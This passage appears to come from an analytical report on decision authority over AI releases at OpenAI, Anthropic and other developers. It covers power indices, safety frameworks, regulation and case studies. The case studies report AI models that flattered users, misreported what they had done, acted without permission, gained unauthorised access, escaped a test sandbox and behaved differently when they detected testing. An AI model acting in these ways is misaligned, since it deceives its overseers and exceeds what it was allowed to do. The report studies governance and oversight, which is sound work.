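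The rules for amending the document have the same gap. Their heading refers to an "approval process", but they don't say who approves a change. Seven people or bodies may propose one, including the SAG, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs. The SSC and the Irish directors then receive any material change "for oversight", and the company publishes it within 30 days. The chief executive may hold the power of approval by default. Alternatively, the lawyers may settle most cases when they judge which updates are necessary. If so, an investigator who interviewed only safety staff would have missed the decision unit.

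OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This practice gives testers more influence, since they need only a well-founded doubt rather than proof of danger. But the company presents it as an example of its caution and does not commit to doing the same in future.

### Veto players

These rules give several bodies a part in a release, but very few of them can prevent one. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is required before a decision can take effect. He used the idea to explain why some governments change their policies less than others. Adding a veto player never enlarges the set of changes that everyone will accept and usually shrinks it, especially if the new player wants something very different from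 the rest.

Who counts as a veto player depends on what happens without agreement. If nobody agrees to release a model, it stays inside OpenAI, so the chief executive is a veto player because nobody below the Board can release it against his wishes. The SAG is not a veto player, as the ban on filibusters shows. The Board is a veto player only for decisions it takes up in time, since the others take effect without its agreement.

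Once the model is public, it stays public unless the chief executive withdraws it or the Board orders him to. Neither can veto the other's decision to withdraw it. Much of the Board's power may therefore depend on whether it reviews a decision before or after launch.

### Measuring the power to decide

The Shapley–Shubik index turns a set of decision rules into numbers. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, and Martin Shubik, an economist, proposed it in 1954 to measure power in committees and legislatures. Suppose that the members agree to a proposal one at a time. At some point a member's agreement turns a proposal that would fail into one that passes, and that member is pivotal. The index assumes that every order is equally likely:

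Power of a member = number of orders in which the member is pivotal ÷ number of possible orders

A release might require both the chief executive and the Board to agree, while the SAG gives advice. These three members can agree in six possible orders.

| First to agree | Second | Third | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Board | SAG | Board |
| Chief executive | SAG | Board | Board |
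| Board | Chief executive | SAG | Chief executive |
| Board | SAG | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| SAG | Chief executive | Board | Board |
| SAG | Board | Chief executive | Chief executive |

The chief executive and the Board are each pivotal in three of the six orders, so each has a power of ½. The SAG is never pivotal and has a power of 0. If the chief executive can decide alone, he is pivotal in every order and has a power of 1.

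At OpenAI, the chief executive alone makes the decisions that the Board does not review. When the Board does review a decision, who decides depends on how one reads the Board's right to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

On the broader reading, the Board can overrule the chief executive in a reviewed case by releasing a model he wanted to withhold or withholding one he wanted to release. It then has all the power in reviewed cases, so its overall share of power is r and the chief executive's is 1−r. Appendix B supports this reading because it does not limit the right of reversal to approvals.

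On the narrower reading, the Board can only block a release, so a reviewed release needs both the chief executive and the Board, and each has half the power in those cases. The chief executive's total is (1−r) + r/2 = 1−r/2, and the Board's is r/2. This reading fits the October 2025 undertakings better because the power to halt a release does not include the power to order one, although the undertakings give the power to halt to the SSC.

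The next table shows the result if the Board reviews one decision in ten, so that r is 0.1.

| Rule for reviewed decisions | Chief executive | Board | SAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Board decides either way | 1−r = 0.90 | r = 0.10 | 0 |
| Release needs both | 1−r/2 = 0.95 | r/2 = 0.05 | 0 |

The chief executive dominates on both readings, so the choice between them makes little difference here. But the value of r is an assumption, because OpenAI does not publish how many decisions its Board reviews and Appendix B does not set a number. The Board also chooses what to review. If it reviewed everything, r would be 1, and on the broader reading the Board would hold all the power and the chief executive none. A low r therefore reflects how the directors use their rights, or how few decisions they hear about, rather than a limit on the rights themselves.

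Counting every decision equally may also understate the Board's power. Suppose a company makes 20 release decisions in a year and its Board reviews 2 of them. If those 2 releases carry 60 per cent of the year's risk, the Board's share of power on the broader reading is 0.10 by number of decisions but 0.60 by risk. Directors with limited time would sensibly concentrate on high-risk releases, but they can do so only if someone tells them which releases those are.

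### Why zero does not mean no influence

The SAG's score of zero means that its agreement never changes whether the rules permit a release, but can still change what the chief executive wants to do. Suppose a chief executive releases 95 per cent of the models her advisers support, but only 40 per cent of otherwise similar models they oppose. On Dahl's measure, their opposition lowers the probability of release by 0.55, even though their score is zero. As with real authority, she may follow their advice because she relies on what they know.

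The SAG also acts before the final decision, and it may rule out the chief executive's preferred options before he sees the case. OpenAI has it approve the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and determine what staff test for. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a High rating requires safeguards, a requirement the chief executive could only ignore openly. It can request more research, which takes time, and bring in independent experts, whose opinions become part of the evidence.

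All these forms of influence depend on the chief executive letting the procedure run. He can replace the members after a year, choose another chair, or go ahead without them. Any of these steps would create a record that employees could ask about, which is a real deterrent but doesn't give the members a veto.

The index can also overstate a unit's influence. A Board that reviews one decision in ten and approves every one scores 0.05 or 0.10, more than the SAG, although its reviews may never have changed a decision. The index also treats every order of agreement as equally likely, but a chief executive who appoints the SAG can often predict what it will recommend.

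### The rules at five other developers

Under OpenAI's process, one person makes the final decision and one body has the explicit power to reverse it. The other large developers divide the work differently, and some barely describe how. Their documents have changed often, so each description below includes a date.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for carrying out the policy. These two made the final decision together. If they chose to release the model, they first had to share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect part of the board.

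The policy appears to have required both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree, which would give the officer a veto that OpenAI's SAG lacks. It did not explain what would happen if they disagreed. The board received notice in time to intervene, but the policy gave it no express power to reverse a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose amendments, but the board had to approve them after consulting the LTBT, so the two could not change the rules that bound them on their own.

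Anthropic replaced the 2025 rules with version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026 and has revised the policy again since. The 2025 rules are therefore evidence about decisions made before that February. For later decisions, they only suggest who may have decided, and an investigator should check this against the version in force at the time.

Google DeepMind names several bodies without making clear which of them decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 required an "appropriate" governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model with dangerous capabilities became generally available. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework gave three examples of bodies that could approve the company's response to such a model: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and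 Safety Compliance Council.

An outsider can't tell whether all three of these councils must approve a plan or only one. If all three must agree, each can block the plan, but if one is enough, a manager could take it to the council most likely to approve it. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses, but this did not clarify who makes the decisions.

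Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 assigned the review of residual risk to research and product teams, joined by reviewers from other disciplines where necessary. A "leadership team" would then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. This separated advice from decisions, but Meta did not list the team's members or explain how they reach agreement. The members could have an equal say, or the chief executive could decide alone.

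Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, is clearer about which offices decide. Staff send their assessments and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, and those officers or their delegates make the final decision. The chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework before adoption. The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, but Microsoft does not describe a procedure for reversing a particular release. The delegates are worth identifying, because the person who signs may be several levels below the person an outsider has in mind.

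xAI took a different approach in 2025. Its risk management framework provided for risk owners, people with responsibility for reducing a particular danger such as cyberattack or loss of control. Owning a risk in this sense means working to reduce it. The framework did not clearly establish whether a risk owner could stop a release, or who could overrule her.

The table compares the six developers. "Not stated" means that the document does not expressly give any body the power, though one may still hold it. For example, company law normally lets a board overrule the executives it appoints, even if the safety policy does not say so.

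| Developer and date of the rules | Recommends | Decides | Can reverse | Amends the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | Board | Chief executive or a designee, after the SAG's advice; the Board can reverse |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | Staff who prepare the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; the board and LTBT receive notice before release | Board, after consulting the LTBT |
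| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not stated | An "appropriate" governance body | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A "leadership team" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the assessments | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not stated; general board oversight | Not stated; the chief responsible AI officer reviews changes |
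| xAI, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The power to amend safety rules deserves as much attention as the power to approve releases. According to these documents, OpenAI's chief executive could relax a rule and then approve a release under the relaxed version, unless the Board intervened. At Anthropic in 2025, the board had to agree to relax a rule, which made the rules harder for executives to change, although the board could still change them at any time.

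The larger comparison of twelve developers' frameworks by Stelling and colleagues suggests that such gaps are normal. Their 65 criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They calculated that a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent.

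The governance criteria include whether each major risk has an owner and whether managers have a committee dedicated to risk. These facts are useful, but they don't establish who decides. xAI's risk owners count towards the first criterion even if they can't stop anything, and a committee counts towards the second whether it can veto a decision or only advise. An investigator should therefore treat a good governance score as a sign that the documents are worth reading, and then check which verbs they use, because "approve", "recommend", "review" and "be informed" confer very different powers.

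### What the law makes developers state

New laws are pushing developers to describe their internal arrangements. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, goes furthest in dividing up the work. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define four responsibilities for severe risks:

- Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces the risks, which would normally belong to a committee of the board or another independent body.
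- Ownership, meaning day-to-day management of the risks. The Code suggests executives who run research or product development, since their work creates the risks.
- Support and monitoring, which should belong to at least one executive who does not also run research or product development.
- Assurance, in which internal or external auditors check that the arrangements are adequate and report to the overseers.

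This division is sensible because it prevents a head of product from being the only person who checks the product's risks. But none of the four roles is simply the power to approve a release, so a developer could fill them all and still leave it unclear whether the monitoring executive can stop a launch or must persuade the owner to stop it.

OpenAI assigns the first of these roles to the directors of its Irish company. Its published document names nobody for the other three, but that document is only a summary of a fuller version the company has for the purposes of the Code. The European Commission's AI Office can see signatories' full frameworks, so it may know who holds each role even when the public does not. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and has to show in some other way that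 it complies with the Act.

California requires less detail. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe the "internal governance practices" it uses to make sure its framework works. It must also describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not have to name the person who makes that decision. OpenAI meets the first duty partly by stating that its two companies maintain structures and practices "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", which does not identify the unit that decides. The useful information is in Appendix B, which the document's next paragraphs refer to.

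That reference may matter legally because California requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If Appendix B counts as part of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive might break the law by ignoring the procedure. But the procedure allows him to decide without the SAG, so it would be hard to violate by leaving the SAG out, and a regulator would have little to enforce.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which focuses on publishing a framework and describing governance practices. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the original wording concerned only responsibility for compliance, and a compliance officer may have no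 power over a release.

These duties all depend on the developer's own description of itself. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 address that weakness by having an outsider check it. How much an audit reveals about who makes decisions will depend on what the auditor may see. An auditor who reads only the framework can confirm that the company has a committee and a procedure. With access to minutes, drafts and approvals, the auditor could check whether the person who was supposed to decide actually did. At OpenAI, the auditor could also count how many release decisions the Board had reviewed and replace the assumed value of r with a measured one.

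## Who decided in recorded cases

OpenAI's written rules give its chief executive nearly all final decisions and let the Board reverse them. The rules can't show whether the chief executive or the Board used these powers on a particular day. Six decisions made between 2022 and 2026 provide a partial check. Four involve OpenAI, one of them together with Microsoft, and two involve Anthropic. The questions for each case are who raised a concern, who recommended a course of action, who decided, who could have reversed the decision, who announced it, and what remains unknown.

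### The 2022 test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve such releases, but Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After publication he admitted that it had, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. His admission is fairly strong evidence that Microsoft bypassed the board, because the company had no obvious reason to say so unless it was true.

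Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified about the test in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she said that launching without initial "safety or board approval" showed that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. She testified under oath, but more than three years after the event, and her testimony supports a general criticism of OpenAI rather than a claim about who gave the order.

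"Board" could mean the joint safety board or OpenAI's own directors, but the directors seem not to have been told about the test and so could not have reversed it. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman reports that an employee told one of them about the missing approval in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

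Someone at Microsoft probably started the test, since Microsoft ran Bing, but it isn't clear whether a senior person at OpenAI agreed to it. If Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the model, the decision unit was a coalition of the two companies, but if Microsoft already had a copy it could use freely, it could decide alone. In both cases the joint safety board had a right of approval, but apparently no means of enforcing it. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test, although its members may have thought the product acceptable by then.

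### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these impressions, then "decided to launch" because of the users' reactions. The account uses "we" throughout and does not identify who weighed the evidence.

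Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI had let its automated tests and user trials "overrule" the expert testers. That summarizes the outcome fairly, but OpenAI's procedure had largely determined it in advance. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A tester with a vague worry about the model's personality had no formal way to make it a reason for delay.

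The testers may not have asked for a delay either. OpenAI does not report that any of them recommended withholding the update, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. This makes the case weaker evidence that a safety unit was overruled.

OpenAI reversed the decision within days. Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reported that Altman had publicly conceded that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" and had promised fixes. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been available for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

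Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. This strengthens the testers' position, but OpenAI did not say who would block the launch.

### Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause if it can't keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

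Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund describe a further justification. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Inside the company, that pressure would have fallen on whoever had to make the declaration.

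Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund, and published a detailed defence of it. He is the most visible influence on the proposal, but his role in drafting it does not show that he approved it. The board probably approved version 3.0, since Anthropic would otherwise have broken its own rules on amendments. Anthropic did not name anyone who proposed or approved the change in its announcement.

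The directors may have argued over the draft for months or accepted it after a few questions. If they accepted it quickly, Karnofsky and whoever worked with him would have had most of the real authority. Successive drafts would help settle which happened, particularly if the directors had removed something or insisted on an addition.

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to existing risk. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule, under which the board would have to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level.

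### Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The same month, Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The incidents are the obvious reason for the halt, but they don't show who ordered it.

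The timing of the halt would help show who ordered it. A security manager may have acted under emergency powers if the halt came within hours of the discovery, but senior executives are more likely to have decided if it came after several days of meetings. An investigator would also want to know who could allow the evaluations to resume, because stopping them removes an immediate danger but also reduces the evidence available for the next release decision.

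### OpenAI's pauses in August

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). "The pause" was really at least three decisions, and different people may have made them:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other work case by case.
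- It paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra.
- It held back its largest reinforcement-learning runs for longer. On 28 August OpenAI restarted one of them under new safety and security requirements.

It is unclear who raised the alarm. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) reports that researchers noticed further anomalies while training a new model, and that "OpenAI leadership" then paused the run. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. Both accounts could be true if they describe different pauses, but iPhone in Canada's appears to be second-hand.

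Altman himself defended the slowdown, saying in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the original failure by saying that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Altman is the most likely person to have decided on the pauses, since the written rules give him the final decision and he took public responsibility for the delay, but he may have approved a step that Pachocki or a security team had already taken.

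The US government learned of a related delay but doesn't seem to have had a say in it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay releasing Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

In *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion of Altman's statement, one commenter suggested that the company wanted an excuse for disappointing finances, and another complained that the company was vague about the dates. The complaint about dates is reasonable, because nobody can compare the pause with the events around it without knowing when it began. Investor documents from July could help test the financial explanation.

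### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the Wall Street Journal and in a statement to other outlets.

Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want, and was worse about pushing ahead with a task without asking permission (Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quoting the Journal). In some tests it misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But it was better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the Journal's report, *Η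 OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Somebody therefore had to decide whether the improvements outweighed the faults.

The statement is good evidence about who speaks. OpenAI let its head of safety systems give the reasons, and she could describe the test results in detail. It is also fair evidence about who raised the concern, since the Associated Press (2026) attributed the concerns to the company's researchers. On who decided, Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", without saying who sets the bar or who judged that the model had missed it. Several arrangements would fit her words equally well:

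- Jain recommended withholding the model and Altman agreed.
- Altman had designated her to make the decision, as OpenAI's framework allows.
- The board's safety committee required the company to stop.
- Executives dropped the model mainly for commercial reasons, and the test results gave them a respectable explanation.

The first reading is the most natural, but the statement doesn't exclude the others. Rai, CBS News and the Associated Press all quote Jain, so their agreement about the reasons isn't independent confirmation.

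The person who announces a decision may not be the one who made it, as OpenAI's choice of speaker earlier that month suggests. The company's president, Greg Brockman, was "the face" of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. A few weeks later, Jain explained the cancellation of its successor. OpenAI probably chose a senior executive to present a new product and a safety specialist to explain a cancellation because they suited the message, not because Brockman had authority over Astra and Jain over its successor.

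The announcement date doesn't show when the decision was made either. Reece presumes that OpenAI arranged the article to lower expectations before the conference. The decision could have been several days old by then, and it may have followed from an earlier one, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

How much OpenAI gave up is also unclear. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, said OpenAI had scrapped the release. Jackson adds that OpenAI intends to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the company gave up a particular release but kept most of the work behind it.

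### The six cases compared

The table gives a confidence grade for each answer, using the standard from the investigator's procedure, except where the answer is "not known".

| Case | Raised a concern | Recommended | Decided | Could have reversed it | Announced it | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test in India, 2022 | An OpenAI employee, to a director afterwards (moderate) | Not known | Someone at Microsoft (moderate) | Microsoft (moderate); the joint safety board (low) | Nobody at the time; Microsoft confirmed it in 2024 (high) | Whether anyone at OpenAI agreed in advance |
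| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers (moderate) | Not known | Unnamed people at OpenAI (high) | OpenAI, which did so within days (high) | OpenAI, with Altman conceding the fault (high) | Who weighed the testers' doubts |
| Anthropic's pledge, February 2026 | Karnofsky and other drafters (low) | Karnofsky, as leader of the drafting (moderate) | Anthropic's board (low) | Anthropic's board (low) | Anthropic, with a separate defence by Karnofsky (high) | How closely the directors examined the draft |
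| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, July 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Anthropic (moderate) | Who could order the halt and end it |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August 2026 | Researchers (low) | Not known | OpenAI's leadership (moderate); Altman himself (low) | Altman or the Board (low) | OpenAI and Altman (high) | Who approved the restart |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers (moderate) | Jain or her staff (low) | Altman or a designee (low) | OpenAI's Board (low) | Jain (high) | Whether any senior executive wanted to release it |

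The answers are most reliable about who made the announcement and least reliable about who made the recommendation. The only answer graded high in the "decided" column names nobody. A reader who relied on news coverage would be familiar with the people who made the announcements and could easily mistake them for the people who decided.

### Cases that never become public

These six cases are not a representative sample of safety decisions. Two became public because something went wrong, and three are acts of restraint that the companies chose to disclose. The remaining case is a change to a published policy, which Anthropic would have struggled to keep secret. None is an ordinary approval that caused no trouble, although most release decisions probably are.

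OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it published a long account of only one, which failed. Testers may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out well. If so, the April case makes their doubts look like a better predictor of trouble than they are.

Selection can also distort estimates of a safety unit's power. Suppose a developer's safety staff object to 10 releases in a year. Managers cancel 2 of the releases and go ahead with the other 8, one of which later goes visibly wrong. If the company announces both cancellations, the public knows of three disputes. The safety staff seem to have won 67 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 20 per cent.

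Public cases can also make safety staff seem less influential than they are. If managers accept 8 of their objections without telling anyone and overrule 2, one of which leads to a scandal, the public sees only one dispute, which the staff lost. The staff appear powerless even though they won 80 per cent of the time. An investigator therefore needs to know how a company decides what to disclose before counting its public cases.

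The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how little outsiders may learn about an approval. The model was already in use when OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-6.1. That same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even so, someone at OpenAI had accepted the remaining risk of releasing GPT-6 Astra, and that person is at least as important as whoever stopped GPT-6.1.

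Jain's explanation compared the new model with the old one, so OpenAI's bar may partly be a rule that a new model can't be worse than the last. Under such a rule, approving one model affects every later decision because it sets the standard for the next. A public refusal may then depend on an earlier approval that received much less attention.

### Leaders, bargains and routines

Routine best explains the GPT-4o launch. The company had decided in advance which tests could block a release, the update passed them, and staff released it. A single decision-maker may have given the final approval, but someone else with the same test results and procedure would quite possibly have approved it too.

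The India test is consistent with a breakdown of the coalition between the two companies. They had agreed on a joint check, but neither appears to have held the other to it. Routine may also have contributed, if Bing's engineers treated the new model like any other feature to test on a few users. Emails between the companies from late 2022 would show whether anyone had discussed the safety board before the test began.

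Anthropic's removal of its pledge is the case that the unitary-actor assumption explains best. The company said openly that some commitments make sense only if its rivals match them, as a theory based on competitive pressure would predict. Bargaining could still explain the details. Version 3.0 removed the pledge but added new public reports, a list of safety goals and some outside review. These additions might have been needed to get sceptical colleagues to agree, or the whole package might equally have been one drafter's idea of a sensible policy.

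Competition explains OpenAI's decisions less well. The company slowed its training in August and gave up a release in September while its rivals continued to sell strong models. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A decision by one leader is the simplest explanation of the August pauses, since they interrupted normal work and Altman defended them in person. The later review of each workload looks more like an organisation working out a new routine.

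The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra could have been one person's decision or the result of a routine comparison with the previous model. Reporter.gr describes it as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, which makes a routine process a less likely explanation. But Altman had joined calls for slower development earlier that month, so he may have needed little persuading. The cancellation would be much stronger evidence of the safety staff's power if internal messages showed that he or another senior executive had argued for the October launch and lost.

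## Units insulated from commercial pressure

An insulated unit is one whose members are protected, by rules on appointment, removal, pay or duty, from the people whose decisions they check. If a senior executive had argued for launching GPT-6.1 Astra and lost, for example, the people who stopped the launch would probably have needed such protection from that executive. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an insulated unit near the top of the company. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors.

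"Independent" is too vague a description of such a unit to check. An investigator can break it into six parts:

- Appointment and removal. A member whom the chief executive can replace next year has a reason to please him this year.
- Pay and shareholdings. Members who own shares lose money if a delayed launch lowers the share price.
- Legal duty. The directors of an ordinary company must look after its shareholders, while the directors of a charity must serve its purpose. The duty determines what they may lawfully take into account.
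- Staff and budget. A part-time committee without staff has to rely on analysis by the people it is supposed to check.
- Information. Members may have a right to see test results and question staff, or they may see only what executives send them.
- The duty to act. If a release needs the unit's approval, silence stops it. If the unit may merely object, silence lets it through.

### What distance costs

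Distance from the business protects an overseer's judgement, but she may also hear less and have less influence. Suppose Larkfield is about to release a dangerous model. An overseer stops the release only if she learns of the danger, objects, and gets her way. The probability that she stops it is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. The numbers below are invented.

| Overseer | Learns of the danger | Objects if she knows | Gets her way if she objects | Stops the release |
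|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who reports to the head of product | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Outside director | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Outside director with her own technical staff | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The outside director is three times as likely to object as the executive, but she stops slightly fewer dangerous releases because she seldom hears about them. Her effect more than doubles if she is given staff. The gain could be smaller in practice, because people in Aghion and Tirole's model share less with a superior who is likely to overrule them.

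### Central banks

Central banks are the best-measured example of insulation. A government that has promised low inflation may want to break its promise before an election, because cheap credit is popular immediately, while prices rise later. Many countries therefore let a central bank set interest rates and make it hard for ministers to dismiss its governor. An AI developer faces a similar temptation when a launch would bring in revenue this quarter and any harm would come later.

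In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks' legal independence with their independence in practice. They scored the central-bank laws of up to 72 countries, from the 1950s to the 1980s, on 16 features. These included the governor's term of office, the rules for dismissal, who settled disputes over policy, and how much the bank could lend to the government. They also counted how often each country replaced its governor.

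In industrial countries, central banks with greater legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but countries that replaced their central bank governors more often had higher inflation. Argentina had almost one new governor a year. A long legal term does little to protect a governor if ministers can push him out anyway.

Turnover is an imperfect measure too. High inflation gives a government a reason to replace its governor, so inflation probably causes some of the turnover. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti also recognised that a governor may keep his post for decades by doing whatever ministers want. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence lasts only where a powerful group wants low inflation and will defend the bank, and he thought this group was often the financial industry. If he was right, some of the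 low inflation attributed to the law may be due to the bank's supporters.

Charters for AI safety bodies are only a few years old, so nobody knows whether they work more like central-bank laws in industrial countries or in developing ones. Inflation statistics show fairly soon whether a central bank is failing, but nobody can measure catastrophic risk from AI so directly. An investigator should therefore find out what happened to overseers after they opposed the chief executive, and who sided with them.

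### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had most of the formal protections in November 2023. It ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, its outside directors held no shares in the company, and investors could not remove them. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned as president the same day.

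Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many also had money at stake, because they had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and only one of the directors who had voted against him, D'Angelo, kept a seat.

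The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. By Hermann and Hermann's definition, it was not the decision unit on that question, because the staff and investors could reverse its choice and were willing to accept the consequences. In Posen's terms, the directors had no strong group behind them, while Altman had the support of almost everyone whose departure could destroy the company. The board was also poorly informed. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and directors who hear so little will struggle to justify a drastic step to employees who know more than they do.

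It is less clear whether the episode tested safety oversight. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Gioino writes that safety was reportedly part of the reason. Both accounts could be right if the directors thought they could not oversee safety under a chief executive they did not trust.

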